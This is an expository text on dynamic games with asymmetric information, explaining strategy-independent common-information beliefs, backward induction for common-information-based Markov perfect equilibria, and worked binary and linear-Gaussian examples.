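# Strategy-independent and strategy-dependent beliefs in dynamic games with asymmetric information

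## Private information, beliefs and backward induction

A dynamic game models several players who act repeatedly, each with her own objective, in circumstances that change over time, partly in response to their actions. It has asymmetric information when some players know things about those circumstances that others don't. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, give the example of an online marketplace, where buyers leave reviews for later buyers and sellers change their prices in response. Each participant has to form beliefs about what the others know, and the others' actions are often the best evidence. How much an action reveals can depend on the strategy behind it. In some games beliefs don't depend on strategies, and an analyst can solve the game one period at a time, starting from the last. In the rest, the analyst has to find beliefs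 and strategies together.

*Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (Nayyar, Gupta and colleagues, 2012) sets out a general model with two players and periods 1 to T. In period t the system is in a state Xₜ, each player picks an action, and the next state depends on the current state, both actions and random noise. Player i's information has two parts. The common information Cₜ is everything both players have observed so far. The private information Pₜⁱ is the rest of what player i knows. In many games it is the player's type, such as her own cost or the quality of her goods, which may change over time.

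A strategy gⁱ has one rule gₜⁱ for each period, which maps the pair (Pₜⁱ, Cₜ) to an action or a lottery over actions. A strategy profile g contains one strategy for each player. Everyone knows how the state moves, who observes what, how the noise behaves and the cost of each outcome. Players in this model minimize expected total cost, so a profile is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can lower her own expected cost by changing her strategy alone. In other papers, players maximize rewards, which changes only the signs.

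### When everyone observes the state

The easy case has no private information. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) opens with a game in which players maximize a discounted sum of payoffs. The actions available in each period depend only on the current state, and that period's payoffs depend only on the current state and actions. All players see the state and the full history. A strategy could still depend on the whole history, for instance by punishing a rival for an action taken ten periods ago, but a Markov strategy depends only on the current state. A Markov perfect equilibrium is a profile of Markov strategies that remains a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories the players never expected to reach.

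With finitely many periods and actions, backward induction finds a Markov perfect equilibrium. In the last period, each possible state defines a one-shot game. The analyst picks a Nash equilibrium of each game (there always is one if players may randomize) and records each player's expected payoff. One period earlier, the analyst adds those values, discounted, to the immediate payoffs and solves the resulting one-shot games, and so on back to period 1. Choosing the same equilibrium after all histories that lead to the same state makes the strategies Markov. The procedure works because the last period can be solved without knowing the earlier play. In every period, if the other players' strategies depend only on the current state and period, a player loses nothing by using such a strategy too.

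*Equilibria for games with asymmetric information* (Anastasopoulos, 2016) adapts a small example from Fudenberg and Tirole's textbook. In each period, two reward-maximizing players decide whether to contribute to a public good. If at least one contributes, both receive a benefit of 1, and each contributor pays her own cost. That cost is either low (L, between 0 and 1) or high (H, between 1 and 2), and it stays fixed throughout the game.

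Suppose first that both costs are public. A player with the high cost never contributes, because contributing gives her 1 − H, which is negative, and staying out gives her at least 0. A low-cost player facing her contributes, since 1 − L is more than the 0 she would otherwise get. If both have the low cost, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 contributes and player 2 free-rides, and another with the roles reversed. None of this depends on past contributions. Given the costs, the value of the last period is therefore a constant, so it does not affect incentives in the period before, and the same one-period solution applies in every earlier period.

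### What private information changes

When costs are private information, a low-cost player 1 gets 1 − L if she contributes. If she doesn't, her expected payoff is the probability that player 2 contributes, which depends on how likely player 2 is to have the low cost and on what she would do with it. From the second period on, player 1 can also learn from player 2's earlier actions, but how much they reveal depends on player 2's strategy. Suppose the high-cost type never contributes. A refusal in period 1 then reveals that player 2 has the high cost if the low-cost type always contributes, but it reveals nothing if the low-cost type also refuses in period 1. Conveying private information through actions in this way is called signaling.

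Backward induction is difficult when beliefs depend on strategies. It starts with the last period, and solving that period requires the players' beliefs there, which depend on strategies from earlier periods that the procedure has not yet reached. Nayyar and colleagues regard this as the essential impediment. In *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions*, Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2023) contrast this with dynamic programming, the version of backward induction for a single decision-maker, where the best rule for a given date does not depend on the rules used before it.

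The equilibrium concept has to change as well. Markov perfect equilibrium requires the strategy profile to be an equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every continuation that starts from a point known to all players. When player 1 doesn't know player 2's cost, she doesn't know which continuation she is in, so the game has no proper subgames. Maskin and Tirole point out that incomplete information calls for a different concept, in which beliefs about a player's type change with her behaviour. The standard choice is perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which pairs a strategy profile with a system of beliefs.

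A second difficulty is the number of strategies. In the public-good game with hidden costs, each period adds one of four possible pairs of actions to the public record, so there is one public history in period 1, four in period 2 and sixteen in period 3. A rule without randomization for period 3 has to name an action for each of 32 combinations of history and own cost, so there are 2³² possible rules, about 4.3 billion. Over all three periods, a player has 2⁴² strategies, about 4.4 trillion. Nayyar and colleagues show that in general the number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with time, because it is exponential in the number of public histories, which itself grows exponentially. The three-period game has only 21 public histories, so it could be solved by hand if one small game per history were enough.

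### The common-information belief

Two players with different private information hold different beliefs, so neither player's own belief can serve as a state that both can see. What they share is the common information, and the object to build on is the belief of an imaginary observer who knows that and nothing more. The common-information belief is

πₜ(x, p¹, p²) = P(Xₜ = x, Pₜ¹ = p¹, Pₜ² = p² | Cₜ ; g),

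where only the rules for periods before t matter in g. The belief covers the players' private information along with the state, because a player who wants to predict her rival's action has to guess what the rival knows. Each player gets her own belief from πₜ by conditioning further on her own private information.

To see how the belief moves, fix the common information at some value cₜ. What remains of player i's rule is a function from private information to actions, γₜⁱ = gₜⁱ(·, cₜ), called a prescription. "Contribute if your cost is cheap, otherwise don't" is one. After the players act, some new common information zₜ₊₁ arrives, typically the actions themselves and perhaps some observations. Nayyar and colleagues prove that, provided common information only accumulates and private information evolves by a fixed rule, the new belief is

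πₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(πₜ, γₜ¹, γₜ², zₜ₊₁).

The function Fₜ combines Bayes' rule with the law of motion of the state, and it is the same whatever strategies the players use. But its inputs include the prescriptions, and players observe each other's actions but not their prescriptions. To update πₜ, a player therefore has to assume something about how the other player chooses.

Sometimes the assumption makes no difference. Take any public history cₜ and any two strategy profiles g and g′ that both give cₜ positive probability. The belief is strategy-independent if

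P(Xₜ = x, Pₜ¹ = p¹, Pₜ² = p² | cₜ ; g) = P(Xₜ = x, Pₜ¹ = p¹, Pₜ² = p² | cₜ ; g′)

for all x, p¹ and p², at every t. The prescriptions then drop out of the update, which shrinks to πₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(πₜ, zₜ₊₁). Observed actions can still matter, since they may be part of zₜ₊₁. A firm's visible investment may well change everyone's belief about its future costs. What can't matter is the reason the firm had for investing, or what it would have done with different private information. The condition on positive probability is there because Bayes' rule has nothing to work with when the history could not have happened. In general, as Tang and colleagues note, probabilities in a dynamic system are only well defined once someone has specified the complete strategy profile, so strategy independence is a special property which one has to check game by game.

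It is worth checking whether beliefs are strategy-independent, because if they are, a game with private information can be solved by a backward induction algorithm. Nayyar and colleagues prove that in finite games this algorithm always finds an equilibrium if players may randomize. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) studies a game in which a principal commits, period by period, to a way of generating signals for a receiver. The backward procedure always has a solution there too, which the paper attributes mainly to strategy-independent beliefs. Similar procedures for games with strategy-dependent beliefs are not guaranteed to have a solution.

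### A type that is High or Low

The smallest example has one informed player, one observer and no payoffs. The player's type is High or Low with probability 1/2 each, and the observer sees her take action a. Write h for the probability that a High type plays a, and l for the probability that a Low type does. By Bayes' rule the observer's probability for High is

(1/2)h / [(1/2)h + (1/2)l] = h / (h + l).

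Suppose a player's type is High or Low with equal probability, and an observer who doesn't know the type sees the player choose action a. If High always plays a and Low plays it half the time, the observer's probability that the player is High is 2/3. If both types always play a, the action is uninformative and the probability stays at 1/2. If only High plays a, the observer is certain that the player is High. The observer's belief is strategy-dependent because the same public record leads to a different belief under each of these strategies.

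Suppose the game continues for another period, in which chance draws a new type that equals the old one with a known probability of 3/4. Under the rules of the game, the observer learns the player's old type before the player moves again. The table gives the observer's probability that the *new* type is High, with and without that disclosure.

| How the player chose in period 1 | Old type High, given a | New type High, no disclosure | New type High, old type disclosed as High | New type High, old type disclosed as Low |
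|---|---|---|---|---|
| High always plays a, Low half the time | 2/3 | 7/12 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Both always play a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Only High plays a | 1 | 3/4 | 3/4 | cannot occur |

After disclosure, the rows agree wherever they have an entry. Even if the observer were badly wrong about how the player chose in period 1, her belief about the new type would be unaffected. The only missing entry is for the case that the positive-probability condition excludes. If only High plays a, nobody can see a and then learn that the type was Low.

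A fresh draw alone would not have been enough, as the middle column shows. The new type depends on the old one, so beliefs about the new type still depend on the old strategy. They would not if the draw ignored the old type. Nayyar and colleagues include a class of such games, where each player's private state depends on last period's public state and actions but not on last period's private states. The rule for the draw could also depend on the action. If playing a made a High type more likely next time, the numbers in the last two columns would change, but each column would still have the same number in every row that has an entry.

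### One controller instead of several players

Control theorists knew about this kind of independence well before anyone used it for games. In their standard problem, a single controller steers a system whose state she can't see. Each period she gets a noisy observation yₜ and chooses an action aₜ = gₜ(y₁, …, yₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁) based on all her observations and past actions, aiming to minimize expected cost. Her belief about the current state, given everything she has observed and done, does not depend on her policy g.

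The proof takes only a few lines in *Introduction*, a chapter of course notes on control with partial observation, which refers readers to Witsenhausen's 1975 work for the general discussion. For two periods, the joint probability of the hidden states and the record is

P(x₁) · P(y₁ | x₁) · 1{a₁ = g₁(y₁)} · P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) · P(y₂ | x₂),

where the factor in braces is 1 if the policy would indeed have chosen a₁ after y₁, and 0 otherwise. To get the belief about x₂, one sums this over x₁ and divides by its sum over all hidden states. The policy factor contains no hidden state. It is the same in every term, above and below the line, and it cancels. Witsenhausen's name for the result was the policy independence of conditional expectations.

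Comparing the calculation with the High/Low game shows why private information makes beliefs depend on strategies. An outsider who sees an informed player take action a weighs each possible type x by its prior probability times g(a | x), the probability that this type would play a. Because g(a | x) varies with x, it remains in the outsider's posterior. When a controller considers her own past action, the corresponding factor is g(a | record), which is the same for every x and therefore cancels. Disclosure helps for the same reason, because it makes the old type part of the record instead of an unknown.

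Policy independence lets the controller treat her belief as an observed state and run dynamic programming on it. Gupta and Murray, in *Lecture Summary*, state that she loses nothing by doing so. A stronger result holds for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. The belief is then Gaussian, with a covariance that does not depend on the data, and she finds the best control by solving the problem as though there were no noise and then plugging in the estimated mean of the state. Engineers can therefore design the estimator and the controller separately, which is called the separation of estimation and control. Nayyar and colleagues describe their condition as somewhat related to a one-way form of this separation.

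Separation depends on memory. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, a two-step problem, the controller at the second step has access to neither the measurement nor the control from the first. Gupta and Murray note that linear controllers are then no longer optimal, although everything else in the problem is linear, Gaussian and quadratic. *Optimal Control for LQG Systems on Graphs* (2014) finds that complete separation also fails in general when linear controllers are at different nodes of a network, although a node's estimates remain independent of some parts of the overall strategy. Distributed control problems like those Gupta and Murray describe have one designer and one cost function, so rivalry can't be the cause of the failure. Beliefs can depend on strategies whenever one decision-maker acts on information that another lacks, but they don't have to. In the High/Low game, disclosing the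 old type is enough to prevent this dependence.

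## A game with one-step delayed sharing, solved backward

In the High/Low game, beliefs stopped depending on strategies once the observer learned the player's old type before the next move. Under one-step delayed sharing, that disclosure happens every period. Each player makes a private observation, acts on it, and then learns what the other player observed and did. Nayyar and colleagues demonstrate their backward induction method on a small game of this kind. They later published the method in the journal article *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Stochastic Games With Asymmetric Information* (2014).

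### The rules

The game has two periods and a state that is either 0 or 1, with equal probability at the start. In each period, player 1 sees the current state x, and player 2 gets a reading y of it that is wrong with probability 1/3. Both players then choose 0 or 1, and the state, the reading and both actions become public. So player 1's type is the current state, player 2's type is her current reading, and the common information consists of all earlier states, readings and actions.

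Both players minimize expected total cost. Each entry in the table gives player 1's cost for the period, then player 2's.

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Costs in state 0 | Costs in state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Player 2 incurs a cost of 1 whenever the actions differ, so her only aim is to match player 1. In state 0, player 1 incurs a cost only if both players choose 0, which she can avoid by choosing 1. In state 1, player 1 incurs a cost of 1 if player 2 chooses 1, and her own action does not affect her cost in that period.

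Her action can still matter later, because the next state depends on whether the actions were equal. After equal actions, the next state is 1 with probability 3/4 if the current state is 0, and with probability 1/2 if the current state is 1. After unequal actions, the next state is 1 with probability 3/5, whatever the current state is.

At the start of period 2, both players know the old state and the old actions, so they agree that the new state is 1 with probability 3/4, 1/2 or 3/5. The full common-information belief also covers player 2's new reading:

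π₂(x, y) = P(X₂ = x | x₁, a₁¹, a₁²) × (2/3 if y = x, 1/3 if y ≠ x).

No strategy appears in this formula, so it also applies after an unexpected action. If player 2 expected player 1 to choose 1 in state 0, but player 1 chose 0, the transition probabilities still determine the belief about the next state.

Beliefs are strategy-independent under one-step delayed sharing even if neither player sees the state exactly. Write y¹ and y² for the two observations from period t, which are public by period t + 1, and use primes for the new state and observations. Then

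πₜ₊₁(x′, y¹′, y²′) = P(y¹′ | x′) · P(y²′ | x′) · Σₓ P(x′ | x, a¹, a²) · P(x | cₜ, y¹, y²).

A strategy could affect only the last factor, the belief about the old state. It cancels there, as it did for a single controller, because the observations behind the old actions are now public. With a delay of two periods or more, beliefs depend on strategies because some actions that have already affected the state are still hidden, and a player has to guess them. *On Stochastic Dynamic Games with Delayed Sharing Information Structure* (Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2016) uses a form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium for games with such delays.

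### Virtual players

Nayyar and colleagues first turn the game into one where nobody has private information. They replace each player with a virtual player who sees only the common information. A virtual player doesn't know the type of the player she stands in for, so instead of an action she picks a prescription, a rule that assigns an action to each type. In the binary game each virtual player has four prescriptions without randomization: always choose 0, always choose 1, copy the type, or choose the opposite of the type.

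The change doesn't alter the set of Nash equilibria. Each strategy gⁱ in the original game corresponds to exactly one strategy for virtual player i, who observes the common information cₜ and picks the prescription γₜⁱ = gₜⁱ(·, cₜ). Corresponding profiles always produce the same actions and costs, so if a player could lower her cost by deviating in one game, her counterpart could do so in the other.

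The two virtual players always know the same things, so every public history starts a proper subgame. Such subgames were missing when players had private information. An analyst can now use Markov perfect equilibrium to solve the game, provided there is a suitable state. The common-information belief can serve as that state under two assumptions.

One condition, which the update rule Fₜ relies on, is that common information only accumulates and private information evolves by a fixed rule. One-step delayed sharing meets this condition because the new common information zₜ₊₁ contains everything the players observed and did in period t, and only the latest observations stay private.

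The other assumption is strategy independence, which means the belief update does not depend on the prescriptions. Both virtual players can therefore compute the belief from the public record alone.

Once the virtual players know the belief, the rest of the history tells them nothing more about future costs. If they choose prescriptions γ¹ and γ², player 1's expected cost for the current period is

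Σ πₜ(x, p¹, p²) · c¹(x, γ¹(p¹), γ²(p²)),

summed over states and types. The history enters only through πₜ. The same holds for the probabilities of the next piece of common information, and hence of the next belief. The belief is therefore a Markov state, which the virtual players control through their prescriptions.

Suppose that virtual player 1 uses a belief-based strategy, so her prescription depends only on πₜ. Virtual player 2 then has a one-person decision problem. She observes the state πₜ, and her expected cost and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and her own choice. Such a problem has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so virtual player 2 has a best response that is also belief-based.

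This holds against any belief-based strategy, including one that is not part of an equilibrium. An analyst can therefore look for equilibria among belief-based strategies alone, because a player would not gain by switching to a more complicated strategy. When beliefs depend on strategies, a player may gain from such a switch. If belief-based strategies form a Markov perfect equilibrium of the virtual players' game, Nayyar and colleagues call the corresponding profile in the original game a common-information-based Markov perfect equilibrium (CIB-MPE).

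### One type at a time

Finding the best prescription looks harder than finding the best action, since a prescription is a whole function. With ten types and two actions there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, prescriptions without randomization. Strategy independence makes the search much smaller. Write Vₜ₊₁¹(π) for player 1's expected cost from period t + 1 onward when the belief at that point is π. Given γ², virtual player 1 chooses γ¹ to minimize

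E[ c¹(Xₜ, γ¹(Pₜ¹), γ²(Pₜ²)) + Vₜ₊₁¹(Fₜ(πₜ, Zₜ₊₁)) | πₜ ].

The prescription matters only through γ¹(Pₜ¹), the action it selects for player 1's actual type. That action can affect both terms, since Zₜ₊₁ may include it. The expression is therefore an average over player 1's types in which each type's contribution depends only on the action selected for that type. Minimizing each contribution separately minimizes the average. With ten types, virtual player 1 makes ten separate choices between two actions.

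If beliefs depended on strategies, the future cost would be Vₜ₊₁¹(Fₜ(πₜ, γ¹, γ², Zₜ₊₁)), which depends on the whole prescription. In the High/Low game without disclosure, how much a High type revealed by playing action a depended on whether a Low type would also have played it. Changing the plan for Low types would then change a High type's future cost, so the virtual player couldn't choose the two types' actions separately.

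Because the choice separates, each step of the backward induction is a standard one-period Bayesian game, in which players know their own types and share a prior.

1. In the last period T, take each possible belief π in turn and solve the one-period game with π as the prior over the state and the types. In an equilibrium of this stage game, each type's action minimizes its expected cost, given the other player's prescription. Record the equilibrium prescriptions and the expected costs Vᵀ¹(π) and Vᵀ²(π), where the T marks the period.
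2. In each earlier period t, do the same with the cost cⁱ(Xₜ, aₜ¹, aₜ²) + Vₜ₊₁ⁱ(Fₜ(π, Zₜ₊₁)), which adds the recorded value of the next belief to the period's own cost.

To play the resulting strategy, a player computes the belief from the public record, looks up her prescription for that belief, and applies it to her type. Nayyar and colleagues prove that these strategies form a CIB-MPE. They also prove that every CIB-MPE satisfies the same backward conditions, so the method finds them all if the analyst carries every equilibrium of every stage game back to the earlier stages.

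### Solving the second period

In period 2 of the binary game, it is an equilibrium for both players to choose 1 whatever their types. Player 2 has zero cost because the two actions match. When player 2 chooses 1, player 1's cost is 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1 whichever action she takes, so she has no reason to change.

This works for every belief. Player 1's expected cost is the probability that the state is 1, and player 2's is 0:

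V₂¹(π) = π(X₂ = 1), V₂²(π) = 0.

Player 1's continuation cost is therefore 3/4 after equal actions in state 0, 1/2 after equal actions in state 1, and 3/5 after unequal actions in either state.

### Solving the first period

Player 2's continuation cost is always 0, so in period 1 she still only wants to match. Player 1 has to add her own continuation cost to her period-1 cost.

| Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Player 1's total in state 0 | Player 1's total in state 1 |
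|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 + 3/4 | 0 + 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 3/5 | 1 + 3/5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 + 3/5 | 0 + 3/5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 3/4 | 1 + 1/2 |

Always choosing 1 is no longer an equilibrium. If player 2 always chose 1, player 1 would prefer 0 in state 0, because unequal actions would lower her total from 3/4 to 3/5. Nayyar and colleagues find an equilibrium where each player chooses the opposite of her type, so player 1 chooses 1 − x and player 2 chooses 1 − y.

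To check this for player 1, start with state 0. Player 2's reading is right with probability 2/3, in which case she chooses 1, and otherwise she chooses 0. If player 1 chooses 1, as the equilibrium requires, her expected total is

(2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(3/5) = 42/60.

If she chooses 0 instead, it is

(2/3)(3/5) + (1/3)(7/4) = 59/60.

Choosing 0 slightly lowers her continuation cost, but the risk that both players choose 0 and she incurs an immediate cost of 1 outweighs this benefit.

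In state 1, player 2 chooses 0 with probability 2/3. Choosing 0 gives player 1 an expected total cost of (2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(8/5) = 52/60, and choosing 1 gives her (2/3)(3/5) + (1/3)(3/2) = 54/60. Her current cost is the same either way, so the difference comes from future costs. She prefers to match in state 1 because matching makes state 1 less likely in the next period.

Player 2 believes with probability 2/3 that her reading is right. If she reads 0, player 1 has probably seen 0 and chosen 1, so she should choose 1 as well. The same argument applies if she reads 1. In either case, she fails to match with probability 1/3.

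Player 1's expected total cost is the average over the two initial states, (42/60 + 52/60)/2 = 47/60, of which 1/6 comes from the first period and 37/60 from the second. Player 2's expected total cost is 1/3. Nayyar and colleagues give the correct total of 47/60 for player 1, but their printed formula includes only the first-period cost.

Player 1's first action reveals the state, since she chooses 1 in state 0 and 0 in state 1. She still has no reason to hide the state, because player 2 will learn it before the next move. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (2026) likewise argues that strategy-independent beliefs eliminate the incentive to signal, which is why dynamic programming can find these equilibria.

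### When players have to randomize

Neither stage game above required randomization, partly because of the equilibrium chosen in period 2. After unequal actions, when the new state is 1 with probability 3/5, there is another equilibrium in which player 1 chooses 1 − x and player 2 chooses 1 − y, as in the first period. Player 1's expected cost is then 1/5 instead of 3/5, because in state 1 player 2 chooses 1 only when she misreads the state. Player 2's expected cost is 1/3 instead of 0.

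Suppose the players use this equilibrium after unequal actions and both choose 1 after equal actions. These rules are still belief-based, but player 1 now wants the first-period actions to differ in both states, while player 2 wants them to match. For any pair of prescriptions without randomization, one player can do better by switching.

An equilibrium exists once the players can randomize. Player 1 chooses each action with probability 1/2 in both states. Player 2 chooses 1 with probability 41/42 after reading 0 and with probability 11/42 after reading 1. Player 1's total expected cost is about 0.73, and player 2's is 2/3.

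Nayyar and colleagues therefore allow behavioral strategies in their existence proof for finite games, where a prescription may assign each type a lottery over actions. Because every stage game has finitely many types and actions, it has an equilibrium in such prescriptions. The backward induction can be completed whichever equilibrium the analyst picks at each step, so at least one CIB-MPE exists.

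This proof depends on the finite horizon because, with infinitely many periods, the number of possible beliefs is generally infinite too. Nayyar and colleagues left existence in that case to future work.

### How much work the algorithm takes

Even the two-period game has too many strategies to check one by one. In period 1, a deterministic rule assigns an action to each of two types, so there are four rules. In period 2, there are 16 public histories, one for each combination of old state, old reading and two old actions. A rule assigns an action to each of the 32 combinations of history and type, so there are 2³² rules. Each player therefore has 2³⁴ strategies, or about 17 billion. Backward induction requires solving only one stage game for the first period and three for the second.

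The number of strategies grows doubly exponentially with the horizon, while the number of stage games that backward induction must solve grows at most exponentially. Each public history leads to a single belief, so backward induction needs at most one stage game per history.

The number of stage games to solve can grow much more slowly than the number of public histories when many histories lead to the same belief. In the binary game, only the latest state and actions matter, and every period after the first has the same three possible beliefs. A ten-period version has about 69 billion public histories in its last period alone, but the analyst has to solve only 28 stage games.

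The computation's running time depends on both the number of stage games and the time needed to solve each one. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, bound the running time for a version of the algorithm that goes through public histories instead of beliefs and in which players maximize rewards. The time is at most the largest number of public histories in any period, multiplied by a polynomial in the numbers of states, joint actions, joint types and periods and in the desired precision. For zero-sum games and games with a common reward, the result is an approximate Nash equilibrium. For other games, the result is guaranteed only to be an approximate correlated equilibrium, a weaker concept in which a shared random signal may coordinate the players' actions.

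Most of the computation comes from the number of public histories. Liu and Zhang show that if players remember everything they have seen and done, the number of public histories in period h times the number of joint types is at least (OA)ʰ⁻¹, where O is the number of joint observations and A the number of joint actions. Sharing less information doesn't avoid this bound, because whatever leaves the public record has to go into the types. The binary game has four joint observations and four joint actions, and it has exactly 16ʰ⁻¹ public histories in period h. These histories produce only three beliefs, but an algorithm that goes through histories doesn't make use of this.

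When beliefs don't repeat this way, Liu and Zhang save time by keeping only the recent part of the common record and solving a smaller, approximate game. For one-step delayed sharing and several other information structures, they prove that an approximate equilibrium can be found in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

The proof requires observations to be informative, meaning that different beliefs about the state lead to noticeably different predictions of what the players will observe. The binary game meets this condition because player 1 sees the state itself. Strategy-independent beliefs make backward induction possible but don't by themselves make it fast. Liu and Zhang also show that with only information sharing or only informative observations, finding even an approximate equilibrium is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least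 as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

### Equilibria that use more of the history

The algorithm finds only belief-based equilibria, but the binary game has others. After unequal actions in period 1, the belief about the new state is the same whether the old state was 0 or 1, so a belief-based strategy must treat the two cases alike. But the players know the old state and could use it to choose which second-period equilibrium to play.

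Suppose the players use the equilibrium with 1 − x and 1 − y only if the actions were unequal and the old state was 0, and both choose 1 otherwise. In the first period they still do the opposite of their types. In state 0, player 1 now expects a total cost of 34/60 from choosing 1 and 43/60 from choosing 0, so she chooses 1. In state 1 her costs are the same as before, and she chooses 0. Player 2 has an even stronger reason to match, because unequal actions in state 0 now lead to an expected cost of 1/3 in the second period.

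No player can gain by deviating after any public history, so this is an equilibrium, with a total expected cost of 43/60 for player 1 and 7/18 for player 2. Compared with the equilibrium found by Nayyar and colleagues, player 1's expected cost is 1/15 lower and player 2's is 1/18 higher. The dependence on the old state is necessary because if the players also used the second equilibrium after unequal actions in state 1, player 1 would want to choose action 1 in that state, and the first-period rules would no longer be an equilibrium.

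Nayyar and colleagues defend the restriction to belief-based strategies with the best-response argument from the virtual players' game. A player needs the rest of the common information only because her rival uses it, so if her rival stops, she can too. Maskin and Tirole call this mutual dependence bootstrapping and make a similar case for Markov strategies when everyone observes the state. They argue that Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, and that under them past events don't affect how players behave in continuations that offer the same choices and payoffs.

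These are reasons to study belief-based equilibria, but they don't show that real players would settle on one. In repeated games, cooperation often depends on punishing a rival for past actions that no longer affect anyone's costs, and belief-based strategies can't do that unless those actions changed the belief. An analyst who wants to know which outcomes are possible, including those sustained by such threats, also has to consider strategies that aren't belief-based.

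Maskin and Tirole also quote an objection about learning, made by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. He considers a bargainer whose strategy is to demand half the surplus in every period, but who has demanded 60 percent for 17 periods. If her strategy ignores the past, the other player must still expect her to demand half next time. Rubinstein thinks this eliminates much of what sequential games are supposed to model, which is how people change their expectations as they gain experience.

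Maskin and Tirole answer that his example suggests uncertainty about the bargainer's preferences, which calls for a Bayesian version of Markov perfect equilibrium. The binary game has no uncertainty about preferences. Its players update their beliefs about the state and each other's readings, but each expects the other to return to her strategy, however often she has departed from it.

The restriction matters less in zero-sum games, where one player's cost is the other's gain. Each player's expected cost is the same in every Nash equilibrium of such a game, so a CIB-MPE gives the same expected costs as any equilibrium that uses more of the history. The binary game isn't zero-sum, which is why using the old state could help player 1 and hurt player 2.

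## Linear-Gaussian games and the other games with strategy-independent beliefs

An analyst could solve the second period of the binary game by going through three possible beliefs. If states and observations can be any real numbers, there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the analyst can't solve a separate stage game for each. In *Common Information Based Markov Perfect Equilibria for Linear-Gaussian Games with Asymmetric Information*, Gupta, Nayyar and colleagues (2014) study a class of such games in which one formula covers every belief.

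### A belief with a moving mean

The state and the players' observations follow linear equations:

xₜ₊₁ = Aₜxₜ + Bₜ¹aₜ¹ + Bₜ²aₜ² + wₜ⁰,  yₜⁱ = Hₜⁱxₜ + wₜⁱ.

All of these may be vectors, with A, B and H as matrices. The initial state and the noise terms w are independent Gaussian variables with mean zero. Both players minimize expected total cost, and each period's cost is quadratic in the state and the two actions.

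In finite games, the independence assumption compares strategy profiles that give the public history positive probability. It needs different wording in linear-Gaussian games because any exact value of a Gaussian observation has probability zero. Gupta and colleagues therefore assume that, for every possible value cₜ of the common information, the belief πₜ does not depend on the players' strategies. The update is again πₜ₊₁ = Fₜ(πₜ, zₜ₊₁).

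It follows that the belief is always Gaussian, even if a player uses a strategy with jumps and thresholds that gives the state a non-Gaussian distribution. Suppose both players use affine strategies, meaning linear functions plus a constant. Then all the variables are jointly Gaussian and, as for a single controller, the belief given cₜ is Gaussian with a covariance that doesn't depend on the values in cₜ. For any given cₜ, some pair of affine strategies could have produced it. Since the belief given cₜ is the same under all strategies, it must be this Gaussian even when the players' strategies are not affine.

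An analyst can therefore compute the covariance for every period before the game starts. Only the mean mₜ depends on what the players observe, and mₜ₊₁ is an affine function of mₜ and zₜ₊₁. The mean can replace the full belief as the Markov state of the virtual players' game, so in a CIB-MPE each player's action depends only on mₜ and her own type.

### The equilibrium equations

Backward induction works because the costs stay quadratic. If a player's expected future cost is quadratic in the next mean, adding it to the current cost gives another quadratic function of the current state, types and actions. Suppose each action is a single number, and write s for the list of the state and both types. The part of player i's stage-game cost that her own action affects is then

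rⁱ(aⁱ)² + 2hⁱa¹a² + 2aⁱ(qⁱ·s + kⁱ),

where the superscripts on the coefficients denote players, and kⁱ depends on the current mean. Setting the derivative to zero for each type gives the two equilibrium equations:

γ¹(p¹) = −( k¹ + q¹·E[s | p¹] + h¹E[γ²(p²) | p¹] ) / r¹,

γ²(p²) = −( k² + q²·E[s | p²] + h²E[γ¹(p¹) | p²] ) / r².

Each player must estimate the state and the other's action. With Gaussian beliefs, a player's estimate of the state is affine in her type, so her best reply to an affine prescription is also affine.

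The ratio hⁱ/rⁱ measures how far player i moves her action when she expects the other's action to change by one unit. If the product of the two ratios is between −1 and 1, each round of mutual adjustment is smaller than the one before. The stage game then has exactly one equilibrium, even if the players can also use non-affine prescriptions. For vector actions, the same condition applies to the eigenvalues of a product of matrices.

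If the condition holds in every period, the game has a unique CIB-MPE, which an analyst can find by solving linear equations one period at a time. But the analyst can't check the condition from the original game's costs alone, because each period's coefficients include future costs that backward induction must compute first. Gupta and colleagues prove that if the condition fails but the linear equations still have a unique solution, a CIB-MPE exists, though it may not be unique.

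### One CIB-MPE and a continuum of Nash equilibria

Their two-stage example has one-step delayed sharing. In the first stage, each player sees the state x₁ with some noise and chooses an action. The players then share their observations and actions. In the second stage, player 2 gets a new noisy reading of the state and acts alone. Write a¹ and a² for the first actions and b for player 2's second action:

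x₂ = x₁ + a¹ + a² + w,  x₃ = x₂ + b + w′.

The initial state and all noise terms have variance 1. Player 1's cost is x₃² + (a¹)², and player 2's is x₃² + (a²)² + b². Both want the final state to be close to zero, but each prefers that the other move it there.

After the first stage, the common belief about x₂ has variance 4/3 and mean

m₂ = (y¹ + y²)/3 + a¹ + a².

Player 2 combines m₂ with her new reading y′ to get the estimate x̂ = m₂ + (4/7)(y′ − m₂), and her best action is b = −x̂/2. The expected costs from then on are

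V¹ = m₂²/4 + 37/21,  V² = m₂²/2 + 41/21.

The coefficient on m₂² is twice as large for player 2 because she also bears the cost of the correction b. She therefore has more reason to act early.

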